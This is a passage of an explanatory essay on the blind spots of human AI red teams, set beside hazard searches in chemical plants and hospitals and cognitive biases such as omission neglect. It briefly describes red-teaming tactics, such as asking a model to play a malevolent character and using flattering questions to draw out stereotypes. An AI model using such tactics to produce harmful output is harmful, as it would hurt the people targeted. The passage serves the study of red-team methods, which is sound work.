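# Systematic blind spots of human red teams searching for AI failures

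## Red teams, hazard searches and the ways they miss things

An AI red team is a group of people, sometimes helped or replaced by software, who try to make an AI system fail or cause harm so they can report what they find. The name comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game in which red pieces stood for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). In American Cold War simulations, red stood for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to test the security of classified computer systems. AI developers took the term from computer security, and its use spread quickly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

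People use a red team's report to find failures to fix. They also take a short or empty list of failures as a sign that the system is safe, and whether they are right depends on what that team was likely to miss.

### One exercise from start to end

In November 2024, fifty-four people from nine Asian countries met in Singapore to try to get biased answers from four language models. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, ran the exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes the exercise in detail from start to finish.

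The organisers first limited the scope to cultural stereotypes that turn up in everyday use. In two online workshops, the invited experts, most of whom specialised in language, culture and society rather than AI, brought examples of bias in nine categories and voted for the three that mattered most in their own country. The workshops led to four broad categories (gender, geography and national identity, race and religion, wealth and class) and an open one for local matters such as caste in India. No country put disability or sexual orientation in its top three, so neither got its own challenge.

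Participants received written instructions to write prompts as ordinary users would, not as hackers, with an example of a wrong prompt beside a right one. They also received fill-in-the-blank templates, sample scenarios and a scoring table. A biased answer earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two, one point if it took three, and nothing if it took four or more. IMDA wanted short examples because it planned to turn the results into a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Teams earned bonus points for covering several categories and for varying their approach.

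Each country's team then tried three of the four models, under code names, once in English and once in its own language. Participants flagged 2,209 answers they thought were biased and wrote down why. Annotators with half a day's training then judged whether each flagged answer was harmful. They marked 1,335 as harmful, including 49.2% of the English answers and 67.2% of those in regional languages. IMDA calls annotation the most difficult part of the project. Annotators struggled with the yes-or-no choice in borderline cases, and some wondered whether a sliding scale would have worked better.

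The public report followed in February 2025, with the categories, many examples and a list of limitations. A headline result was that 86.1% of the accepted cases needed only a single prompt. IMDA takes this to mean that bias is easy to elicit. That may well be true, but a scoring rule that gave triple points for a single prompt would raise the figure whatever the models were like. Participants also could not score a point for a stereotype that surfaced only in the tenth message of a conversation.

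### How much practice varies

The Singapore exercise is one design among many. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that their instructions differed on thirteen dimensions. Instructions range from a single line to several hundred words, and time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some instructions never define harm, while others provide a full classification with criteria. Two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same kind of harm may give their testers instructions with almost nothing in common.

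Red-teaming exercises differ just as much in size. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports that twenty people, working for 45 minutes each, made 82 attempts, of which evaluators judged 52 successful and 14 ambiguous. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs public red-teaming contests, reported 1.8 million attempts in one month against 22 models, with about 62,000 successes. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce an output judged harmful, was 63% in the first exercise and 3.4% in the second. The lower rate doesn't show that the contest's models were safer, because the two exercises counted success by different rules and the contest's entrants had to produce one of 44 specified behaviours from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

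The choice of testers also matters. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six publicly reported cases and found teams made up of handpicked experts, crowdworkers or event visitors, and language models. The experts usually had more time and sometimes had versions of the model without its safeguards. Crowds had limited time and tended to stay in areas where harmful outputs were easy to produce, so harder areas could go entirely untested. Six cases is a small sample, and companies do not publish everything they do, but the pattern fits the best-documented early exercise.

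For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an assistant and "make the AI behave badly". The workers got a short list of example topics and no definition of harm. After each message they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. They produced 38,961 attacks, but about fifty people accounted for some 80% of them, and some workers saved effort by reusing one template with different words filled in. The models are long obsolete, but the exercise is still worth studying because the researchers published their instructions, their data and a frank account of its gaps.

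### Searching for hazards without an AI in sight

Engineers searched for failures in dangerous systems long before anyone tested a chatbot. Hazard identification is the step in safety work that lists what could go wrong, before anyone estimates how likely or how bad it is. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes the basic process that methods for doing this share. An experienced team from several disciplines gathers documents about the system, then works through it step by step, looking for hazards.

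A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is the most common method for finding hazards in the chemical industry. According to Primatech, a firm that specialises in such studies, a team of three to eight people divides the plant into sections called nodes, mostly single pipes and vessels, and states what the designers intended for each. The team then combines fixed prompts called guide words, such as "no", "more" or "reverse", with process variables such as flow or pressure to produce deviations such as "no flow". For each deviation, the team identifies its possible causes, its consequences and the existing safeguards, and records them on a worksheet. A complicated node can take six hours.

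In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists how each component or step can fail, and with what effect. Aerospace and car companies have used it widely, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber note in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012). Potts and colleagues ran a healthcare version with five staff members of a London service for patients on blood thinners. For each step, the group asked how it could fail and why, then scored every failure from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for severity. They combined the scores using a colour chart and decided whether to analyse a failure further only if it was amber or red. The group identified 72 risks in six hours.

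The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is quicker and looser. The team takes a whole system or subsystem and asks "what if" questions by category: operating errors, maintenance, loss of power and so on. ASEMS's *SWIFT*, a guide from the UK Ministry of Defence, advises teams to brainstorm before turning to a checklist, so that they do not rely on the checklist for ideas. At the London service, a second, matched group considered questions such as what would happen if nobody obtained the patient list, and found 61 risks in two hours. Fewer than half of the hazards on either group's list appeared on the other's. According to the guide, SWIFT depends entirely on what the participants know and has no formal structure that a reviewer could use to check for missed questions.

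### What counts as a blind spot

A failure class is a group of failures that share a cause or a setting, such as failures that appear only in long conversations. A blind spot is a failure class that a team misses for a lasting reason, so more effort of the same kind would not find it. This condition distinguishes blind spots from other cases in which a team finds nothing.

One way red teams miss failures is through bad luck. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) summarises a second Singapore exercise, in which over eighty people tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. The same prompt could fail on one occasion and succeed on another. Suppose the right sort of prompt works 2% of the time, independently on each try. The chance that *n* such tries all fail is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 13% after a hundred tries and 0.2% after three hundred. More tries therefore make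 a random miss less likely, but they don't help a team that never writes the right sort of prompt.

A team may also run out of time or lack access to part of the system. It usually knows what it left out and can say so in its report, and more time or access would fix the problem. The Singapore limit of three prompts, for example, was deliberate and disclosed. Such limits can still become blind spots once they are normal practice. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of red-teaming prompts, most of them doctoral students. Nineteen worked only on single-turn exchanges, which consist of one prompt and one reply. Adding more single-turn prompts will not uncover failures that appear only in long conversations.

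Other failures could not have been foreseen with the knowledge of the time. This is hard to judge afterwards, when everything looks obvious, but a workable test is whether anyone else with much the same information thought of the failure. Ganguli and colleagues found, while informally testing their own models, that asking the assistant to play a malevolent character produced harmful replies. The crowd's dataset contained no attacks of this type, so the crowd had missed a foreseeable failure.

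They also observed no attacks involving computer code, although the models had learned partly from code. With nearly 39,000 attempts, chance is a poor explanation. The researchers suggest that testers with more technical expertise might have tried it, or that the instructions could have mentioned it, and either would be a lasting reason. (They hand-labelled only about 3% of the conversations, so a few such attacks may have escaped them.)

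### Four places to lose a failure

Several steps have to go right before a failure gets fixed. In an invented example, an appliance shop is about to launch an AI assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up orders and changes deliveries. When two people share an account, the assistant will tell either of them the delivery address the other has just entered. That is dangerous for someone who has moved out to get away from a violent partner. Six testers have a week to find this failure.

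A red team may miss a hazard because nobody thinks of it. For example, testers who picture thieves and pranksters might spend the week trying to get into strangers' accounts, without considering that the person to worry about might have every right to log in.

Testers may also think of a possible failure but not test for it. For example, a tester might suggest trying a shared account when each test account has only one holder, and setting up a shared one requires a request to another department. Meanwhile, the team is finding plenty of other failures. Real incentives can have the same effect, as when the Singapore scoring table gave participants no reason to pursue an idea that needed a fourth prompt.

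Testers can also see a failure and not recognise it. Suppose a tester with a shared account asks where the last parcel went, and the assistant gives the address. The tester sees a correct answer to a logged-in customer and moves on, without considering that the parcel may have been someone else's. There is good evidence that people disagree about what counts as a failure. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate the success of a sample of attacks, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no. The researchers also doubted whether their crowdworkers could tell a dangerous answer about explosives from a useless one. In Singapore, annotators judged only the answers that participants had flagged, so they did not review biased answers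 that seemed normal to the participants.

Finally, the testers may recognise the failure, but the organisation may not fix it. The tester writes it up, but the reporting form has boxes for offensive language and for leaks to strangers, so the tester files it under "other". A manager sees that the customer had logged in, marks the behaviour as intended, and the shop launches on schedule. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes a performance unless the organisation tracks each finding, ranks it, fixes it and checks that the fix has not broken something else. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an organisation has done this. Feffer and colleagues found published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases in their 2024 survey.

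Where the finding was lost makes no difference to the person whose address leaked, but it matters to the shop, because hiring testers with different experience will not help if the form has no place for what they find. Lack of imagination is not the only lasting reason that red teams miss failures, since a form with the wrong boxes will lose the next finding of this sort as well.

### Imagining and trying

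The main difference between the two activities is that a HAZOP team mostly imagines failures, while a red team can try to cause them. The HAZOP engineers work from drawings and experience rather than bursting a pressure vessel to see what happens, so what they enter on the worksheet is largely a judgement. A red teamer can type a message and see the result in seconds.

Red teams can try prompts out, which is a great advantage because it turns up facts that would be hard to guess or to settle by discussion. When IMDA looked at which prompts had worked, it found that flattering questions, such as which Chinese city was the richest or which Korean province had the prettiest people, were particularly good at drawing out stereotypes.

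But quick results also steer testers to where success is easy, which probably helps to explain why the crowds in the 2024 survey stayed there. They can also mislead, since a good idea that happens to fail on its first try looks just like a bad one. A HAZOP team has less of this trouble, because keeping a far-fetched deviation on the list takes a few minutes of talk, and the team runs no trials in which a good idea could fail by chance.

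So the industrial evidence should apply best to failures that nobody thinks of, because engineers and red teamers both have little to rely on there except what they know and what someone prompts them to consider. It is a weaker guide to failures that a red team tries and fails to produce, or produces without recognising them.

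## What hazard searches in industry and medicine miss

Safety researchers have tried since at least the early 1980s to measure the completeness of competent teams' hazard searches, meaning the share of a system's real hazards that a search finds. Their results suggest that one team using one method commonly misses a third of the hazards, and possibly far more. The estimate depends on what the researchers compare the search with, and every available comparison is flawed.

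### A share of an unknown total

Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, define completeness in two ways, as the proportion of potential risk sources that an analysis finds and as the proportion of the actual risk, measured as expected loss, that it finds. If one of a plant's ten hazards accounts for 90% of the expected loss, a team that finds only that hazard is 10% complete by count and 90% complete by loss. Researchers usually measure completeness by count, which doesn't show whether the missed hazards were serious.

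Nobody can calculate either figure directly, because that would require already knowing the full set of hazards the search is meant to find. The number of findings is no substitute. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka et al., 2026) reports that teams in a Finnish children's department found between 5 and 11 possible failures in each of the eight processes they examined. Hospital teams in London have found 50 or more in a single process. The Finnish processes may have been simpler, or the two to four hours that each team spent may have been too short, and the totals do not show which. A team can also inflate its total by writing down everything that comes up, so Taylor and colleagues also track what they call discrimination, the proportion of listed risk sources that later turn out to be real.

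Some engineers conclude that completeness is impossible. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, calls this conclusion very odd. Ladkin advises analysts to state an objective criterion and show that they have found every hazard it covers. This is feasible in some cases. For example, an operator can get a step wrong in a limited number of ways (too early, too late, not at all, on the wrong valve), and a team can work through all of them for every step. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, similarly says that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. But a team can satisfy its own criterion and still miss hazards the criterion doesn't cover.

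To find hazards that a search missed, researchers compare its results with other evidence. They can use accidents and incidents, which reveal hazards that certainly exist, but only those whose effects somebody has already noticed. They can also have an independent team search the same system, or search it again with another method. Either approach will expose hazards that the original search missed, but not those that every search missed, so these comparisons can't show that a search was complete.

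### Two groups at one clinic

Potts and colleagues kept many conditions the same when they ran an FMEA and a SWIFT workshop at the London service for patients on blood thinners. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. The groups worked on the same day in the same room, with the same two facilitators and the same diagram, which broke the clinic's work into tasks such as inviting the patient and deciding the dose. But the FMEA group had nearly three times as long as the SWIFT group.

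Two of the researchers then separately marked which risks appeared on both lists. Their agreement was moderate (0.48, where 1 is perfect), so they added a category for partial matches and discussed their differences until they agreed.

| List | Also on the other list | Partly on the other list | Not on the other list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 17 | 11 | 33 | 61 |
| FMEA | 16 | 14 | 42 | 72 |

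The rows do not match because a broad entry on one list sometimes covered two or three narrower ones on the other.

Agreement varied widely between tasks. For measuring how fast a patient's blood clots, each group listed five risks, and four of them matched. For scheduling appointments, the SWIFT group listed five risks and the FMEA group listed thirteen, but none fully matched.

The unmatched risks included serious ones. The FMEA group gave twelve risks its highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of the twelve had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, including a failure to make sure the patient understood a new dose. Yet nine of the ten participants said their own workshop had identified the most serious hazards, so a team's confidence in its coverage is evidently a poor guide to whether it has missed something important.

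Differences in wording probably hid some agreement here. Two of the seven risks without a match were documenting an incorrect dose and having no way to edit wrong information in the record. The SWIFT list included entering a dose incorrectly in the record and a clotting result that staff could not change after entering it. These look like near matches, but the researchers had paired the SWIFT entries with other items.

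Still, wording cannot explain most of the gap. If every partial match counts as a full one, the FMEA group found 46% of the SWIFT group's risks, and the SWIFT group found 42% of the FMEA group's. The two lists together then contain about 104 different risks, of which the FMEA group found 69% and the SWIFT group 59%. If all the entries are real hazards, these are the highest figures for completeness that the groups could have reached, since there are presumably risks that neither thought of. (Potts and colleagues put the total at about 190, on stronger assumptions.)

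It is much harder to say why the lists differ, because the groups differed in method, membership and time. The shared facilitators are less of a worry, because any ideas they carried from the morning into the afternoon would have made the lists more alike.

### Changing the team and keeping the method

*Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) describes two teams that used the same method, FMEA, to analyse the same process, the use of vancomycin and gentamicin. These antibiotics can damage the kidneys and hearing, so staff have to check the level in the patient's blood and adjust the dose. The teams came from two London hospitals with shared antibiotic guidelines. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, one nurse and one pharmacist, and met four times for 90 minutes. Both had the same facilitators, ground rules, and start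 and end points.

The teams drew much the same map of the process, and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. Shebl reports this overlap as 17%, dividing by the 100 entries in the two lists combined, but that total counts each shared failure at least twice. By the measure Potts and colleagues used, a little over a third of each team's list appeared on the other's. For the clinic groups, the figure was about a quarter counting only full matches, and somewhat over 40% including partial ones.

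So two teams using the same method disagreed about as much as two teams using different methods. Each study had only one pair of teams, which is too few to compare the effects of people and methods precisely. Shebl's teams were also less alike than the clinic's groups, since one had a laboratory manager and two pharmacists and the other had four pharmacists and nobody from the laboratory. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the clinic's disagreement entirely to SWIFT or the shorter meeting.

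The teams agreed even less about which failures mattered. They scored each one from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplied the three scores. Confusing one patient with another scored 12 with one team and 168 with the other, and giving a dose at the wrong time scored 100 and 576. The teams' top-five lists had no failures in common. If the hospital had acted only on failures scoring above 200, it would have addressed none of the failures that one team had listed.

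### Comparing the lists with what went wrong

Shebl and colleagues then compared the two teams' findings with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 52 reports about the two antibiotics, 22 fell within the scope of the exercise. Thirteen of these, or 59%, described types of failure that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven described omitted doses and two described prescriptions for the wrong route, such as a drip instead of a tablet.

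It is debatable whether the omitted doses were a blind spot. Fourteen professionals spent six hours in meetings without writing down that a patient might not get the drug. But both teams had listed the drug being out of stock and the patient having no tube in a vein to receive it, either of which could lead to a missed dose. One team had also listed giving the drug by the wrong route. Someone who matched the reports to causes rather than outcomes might have counted several of the nine as found, which would have made the 59% a good deal higher.

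The 59% figure may also be too generous. Staff report only a small share of what goes wrong, and failures that nobody notices or admits to cannot count against the teams. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which the reporting system picked up about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records. The researchers also sent the completed analysis to 56 professionals who had been invited to join the teams but had not taken part. Only three replied, but one of them pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight.

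At the blood-thinner clinic, Potts and colleagues could draw on incident reports, interviews, the minutes of a supervising board, and root cause analyses, which staff had already carried out to trace incidents back to their causes. They compared this material with the workshop lists narratively, without counts, but the overlap was even smaller than between the two workshops. The earlier work had identified communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood, or the possibility that the electronic record might disagree with the paper record that patients carry.

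The researchers trace much of this to the diagram. It covered only work the clinic controlled, whereas the root cause analyses and interviews strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients passed from one service to another. Both groups followed the diagram, so a second team working from it would probably have had the same gap. The FMEA group also left out at least one hazard it had thought of. It raised the question of whether patients understood their treatment, but set it aside because it did not readily fit the structure of the exercise, and kept only a narrower entry about new doses.

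### Changing the method and keeping the team

In Denmark, Taylor and colleagues did roughly the reverse of Shebl's experiment. Mostly the same small team analysed one chemical plant several times with different methods during its design and construction. The plant was a new unit for separating methanol, which is poisonous and flammable, from another product. They then saw what problems arose when the company tested the finished plant in November 1980.

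The team began with a HAZOP, which took a day, and then carried out an action error analysis. For each of the fifteen steps in the operating procedure, they worked out what would happen if the operator did it too early, too late, for too long or to the wrong object, or left it out. They then spent twenty minutes on a hazard tree, a branching checklist based on some 2,000 accident histories. Finally, the safety officer carried out a round of checks.

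Using HAZOP alone, the team found 35% of the roughly 200 significant hazards identifiable from the plant's diagrams. The action error analysis raised the total to 99%, the hazard tree to 99.5% and the safety officer's checks to 100%. The design changes split similarly, with 12 resulting from the HAZOP and 23 from the action error analysis.

The final 100% is true by definition, because Taylor and colleagues assumed they had found every hazard by then. They wrote their interim report just after the plant started up, and any hazard that appeared later would lower all the percentages. They also excluded incidents during repair and maintenance from the beginning.

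It would be unfair to read the 35% as a general score for HAZOP. The team did not have the operating procedures when it carried out the HAZOP, and so had little chance of finding hazards that depended on them. The plant also worked in batches, which meant that "normal" was different at each step. Taylor and colleagues considered HAZOP fairly complete for plants in steady operation. The more interesting point is that this HAZOP was complete by its own criterion, at least in principle: it should have covered every disturbance in every part of the plant. The valve that an operator opens by mistake, or forgets to close, was outside the criterion. (Ladkin does not suggest that a team should stop once it has met its criterion, and this case shows why.)

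About twenty more hazards did not show on any diagram and were found only during testing. Counting these, the desk analyses had found about 90% of the total. One was a neatly installed drain that would have sent a jet of hot water against a neighbouring pipe and splashed the operator. Another was a valve fitted backwards, which several engineers examined several times before anyone noticed, because the installation "looked correct".

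The most alarming discovery during testing was that a single fault in the control electronics could open the valve at the bottom of the heated vessel at any time, possibly releasing boiling methanol. The engineers found that they had already recorded the general problem on an old action sheet. But the sheet was ambiguous, and they had made some partial improvements, so nobody had completed the fix.

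### Hazards that teams miss repeatedly

These studies give numbers for a few places. Accident investigators and consultants have seen many more, but they mostly offer kinds of omission rather than rates. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009) draws on cases from the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Its verdict is that companies go on misapplying these techniques, which leaves hazards "either undetected or unappreciated". Miller and Lakhani (2025), in *PHAs*, list ten common misses from their experience as consultants, without saying how common each one is. ("PHA" stands for process hazard analysis, an umbrella term that covers HAZOP, FMEA and what-if methods.)

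Several items on the consultants' list concern hazards that a team has found but not thought through. For example, a team may write "potential overpressurization" without saying how high the pressure could go. A vessel may only bulge at 1.3 times its permitted pressure, but it will almost certainly burst at 3.5 times.

Investigators select accident cases because something went wrong, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often hazard studies fail. Nor can they establish that an omission was unusual, since many plants without accidents may have the same gap. Consultants see a wider range of studies, but they also sell them, which may bias their accounts. The best-supported kinds of omission are those that also appear in the direct comparisons.

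The best-supported gap in hazard searches is start-up, shutdown and maintenance. Taylor and colleagues note that HAZOP teams usually concentrate on the normal operating state, and even their own action error analysis needed extra questions about stopping and restarting. For example, if operators stopped the plant partway through distilling under vacuum and then restarted it, the heating could get ahead of the vacuum pump. Vapour could then pass through the condenser and block the cold trap behind it. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (2017), a review of thirty years of attempts to improve these methods, Cameron, Mannan and colleagues still list different modes of operation among the significant challenges.

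The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that reports having led many thousands of HAZOPs, agrees about start-up but is much more optimistic overall. In its experience, well-run studies find nearly all of the major accident scenarios, and when they miss one, it is usually because the client did not agree to a study of start-up. This is the firm's account of its own work, and it comes with so many conditions (a fully competent leader, expert members, up-to-date drawings and procedures, separate studies of start-up, shutdown and maintenance) that almost any miss could be blamed on an unmet condition.

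The firm is surely right, though, that some hazards go unnoticed because nobody does the study. Staff at the Finnish hospital proposed 19 topics for FMEA and completed eight. Seven of the others were not completed because participants had no time, and three because the person in charge did not think the analysis was necessary.

Miller and Lakhani also list human error, in the form of operators' mistakes, departures from procedure and poor training. The Danish HAZOP fits this well, but the hospital studies do not. The antibiotic teams listed little besides human error, such as wrong doses, wrong labels and results that nobody checked. The difference probably comes from how the methods divide up the work. HAZOP goes through a plant vessel by vessel, so it misses people's actions. The clinic's groups went through a series of tasks and missed problems with equipment and premises. Neither group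 considered whether the machine that measures clotting worked properly or whether the rooms were suitable, although the clinic's board had discussed both. An AI red team that divides its work by type of harmful output may develop gaps in the same way, though this is an inference from factories and clinics.

In all of this evidence, organisational failures get less attention than individual slips. The antibiotic teams named time pressure and poor communication as causes of a missed test or a late dose, but not as hazards to investigate in their own right.

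Teams also miss hazards at the edge of whatever they are studying, where one unit or organisation meets another. The clinic's trouble with family doctors is one example. Taylor and colleagues had particular problems with components on the boundary of their plant. They discovered that one storage tank needed a device to prevent a vacuum, but only because the action error analysis strayed past that boundary. Safeguards can also create such hazards. Miller and Lakhani warn that teams record a relief valve as protection against high pressure without asking where it discharges, which might be next to people or a source of ignition.

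Computers add connections that do not appear as pipes on a drawing. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP and similar tools rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete, partly because of computers and the changing role of people. Leveson is promoting a rival approach, which is a reason to discount the claim somewhat. But in 1982 Taylor and colleagues, whose plant ran on a single programmable controller, already reported an acute need for ways to analyse control programs.

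Teams also miss hazards because of the rules they set themselves. Many dismiss a severe scenario because it would take two independent failures at once, which engineers call double jeopardy. Miller and Lakhani object that catastrophes rarely have a single cause. The Danish team required that no single equipment failure or operating error lead to a release or anything similarly serious, and it looked at pairs of failures only in selected cases. That is a reasonable way to finish a study in a few days, but a hazard needing two failures could remain in the plant without counting against the analysis.

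Finally, a list of hazards that is correct when a team writes it can be wrong a year later. US rules require companies to revalidate a process hazard analysis at least every five years, but Miller and Lakhani find that teams often work without records of what has changed in the meantime. Shebl and colleagues expect results in hospitals to go out of date quickly, as guidelines, technology and junior doctors change. At the Danish plant, the list went out of date almost at once. The plant's controller was supposed to stop filling a waste drum at 100 kg, but during trials the engineers noticed that an operator could press the button again and overfill it. They fitted a second safeguard, which allowed filling only when an empty drum was in position, but later removed it because they needed an extra drum to catch the drips.

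## Anchoring on known failures, availability and the wording of the task

Both groups at the London clinic missed problems that earlier investigations there had found, so ignorance cannot fully explain what hazard teams leave out. Psychologists have described several habits of judgement that might make a knowledgeable team overlook something, and some have good experimental support. But most of the experiments involve people working alone on cars, toys or causes of death, so applying the results to a hazard team or a red team requires an argument. The wording of a red team's instructions may matter too, and researchers have measured its effect, though with AI attackers rather than people.

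### Telling the biases apart

Anchoring, in the strict sense, means starting an estimate from some value and adjusting too little away from it. Suppose a manager at the appliance shop mentions that the old assistant gave wrong answers in 1% of chats. Testers may then estimate the new assistant's error rate at 2%, although their own trials point to 5%.

People can also anchor on their own guesses. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which people gave a range they thought had a 98% chance of containing an unknown quantity. The true value fell outside their range in 20% to 50% of cases, instead of 2%. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed this to people starting from a best guess and not moving far enough from it in either direction.

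Writers on hazard studies use "anchoring" more loosely. Baybutt's conference slides, *Psychology of Decision Making in PHA* (2015), define it as relying too heavily on the first piece of information offered, and apply this to a facilitator's suggestions about which deviations a team should consider. Such a suggestion gives the team a place to start looking rather than a number to adjust, and the team stays nearby. In a red team, anchoring on known failures likewise means searching close to failures already seen or supplied as examples and neglecting different ones. If the shop's testers begin by reading three transcripts in which the old assistant swore at a customer, they may spend much of their week trying to make the new one swear. Psychologists who study invention call this fixation, and the evidence for it is separate from the evidence on anchoring in estimates.

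Availability is the tendency to think of something, and to judge it likely, when examples of it come easily to mind. Testers can draw these examples from memory, without anyone giving them one. The shop's testers may all remember a news story about a chatbot that insulted people, but none about one that gave away an address, so they test for insults.

Slovic and colleagues report that American students and members of the League of Women Voters judged homicide about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about eleven times as many people. Two newspapers, one on each coast, had carried about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost a hundred times as many people. Slovic and colleagues note that newspapers may follow their readers' interests as well as shape them. The habit seems to extend from judging frequency to generating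 ideas. George and Wiley (2020), in *Need Something Different?*, describe a default tendency to rely too heavily on familiar or easily accessible information.

Omission neglect occurs when people look at a list of possible causes, fail to notice that important entries are missing, and treat the list as more complete than it is. For example, the shop's test plan might have sections for insults, wrong prices, leaks to strangers and "other", with "other" left for the last hour on Friday.

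Framing occurs when people respond differently to the same task because it is worded differently. Suppose half the shop's testers get a sheet asking them to confirm that the assistant is ready, and the other half get one asking them to find reasons to delay the launch. Both groups test the same assistant in the same week, using the same definition of a failure. If the group looking for reasons to delay reports more failures, the difference is due to framing. It would not count as framing if that group's sheet had also told them to try shared accounts, because they would then have had a different task.

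Confirmation bias is looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, or giving such evidence too much weight. A tester who is sure that the login system protects customers might enter a few wrong passwords, watch the assistant refuse, and record a pass. The bias mostly distorts how people test ideas they already have, so a team free of it could still never think to test what happens when two people share an account.

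Any of these habits could have produced the same gap in the shop's report, so it is hard to tell from a missed failure which bias caused it. Experiments can make this easier because the researcher controls what people see.

### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the classic experiment on omission neglect in 1978 and describe it again in *Facts vs. Fears*. They used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes and then into more specific ones. Their tree, for a car that fails to start, had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

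One group of students saw the full tree. Two other groups saw pruned versions, each missing three of the six branches. All the students read that the major categories probably did not cover every possibility, which was why there was a category for everything else. They estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

Removing a branch from the diagram doesn't change how often cars break down, so the students with a pruned tree should have moved the missing branches' whole share to "all other problems". Students with the full tree gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to all other problems. When the first three were missing, students should have given "all other problems" the sum, 46.8%, but they gave it only 14%.

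| Group | People | Branches removed | Given to "all other problems" | Should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | none | 7.8% | |
| Students | 29 | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | battery, fuel, other engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | none | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the removed branches' share went to the branches that remained. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2% when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed.

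The mechanics, who had about fifteen years' experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", whereas students with the same pruned tree moved about 16%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems to understate this difference. The groups of mechanics were small, so the difference may be partly chance, but on these figures expertise helped a good deal and still left more than half of the error in place. If the same holds for red teams, experience will only partly protect testers who receive a list of harms with a category missing.

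In a follow-up, people who saw a pruned tree also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason at all. This is probably the more worrying result for readers of red-team reports. By analogy, a manager may think the same system is safer when its test plan lists three kinds of failure than when it lists six.

The experiment is limited evidence about how people search for failures. Participants divided failures among categories, and nobody asked them what the diagram had left out. If asked, many would surely have thought of the ignition. The "should have been" column also comes from other people's estimates rather than repair records, so the experiment measures disagreement between the groups, not their accuracy.

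The 1978 results also leave it unclear why people underestimated "all other problems". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first was availability, meaning that people don't think of spark plugs when the ignition branch is missing. The second was ambiguity, since a person might think of spark plugs but count them under "other engine problems". The third was credibility. A person might assume that whoever drew the diagram knew about cars and would have listed anything important, so a low figure for "all other problems" would be a sensible inference rather than a bias.

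Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the fault tree's cover story was. They also isolated availability by watching people come up with causes, and measured ambiguity by separately watching people sort causes into categories. They concluded that biased availability broadly threatened estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity made the estimates worse whenever a tree's designers could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the underestimation, even though participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looked like.

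Testers may still defer to the people who write their instructions, because a cover story in an experiment carries much less authority than a document from one's own head of safety. The finding on ambiguity applies more readily to red teams, because they also sort what they find into categories. If the shop's form has one box for privacy and another for delivery errors, testers may split reports of the leaked address between them, and the problem will look rarer than it is.

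### Examples that narrow a search

Experiments on fixation do measure what people come up with. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) had 94 students spend twenty minutes inventing toys and twenty more inventing creatures for another planet. The instructions asked for as many new and different designs as possible. Just before each task, about half the students looked at three examples for 90 seconds. The example toys all involved a ball, electronics and a lot of physical activity, and the example creatures all had four legs, two antennae and a tail.

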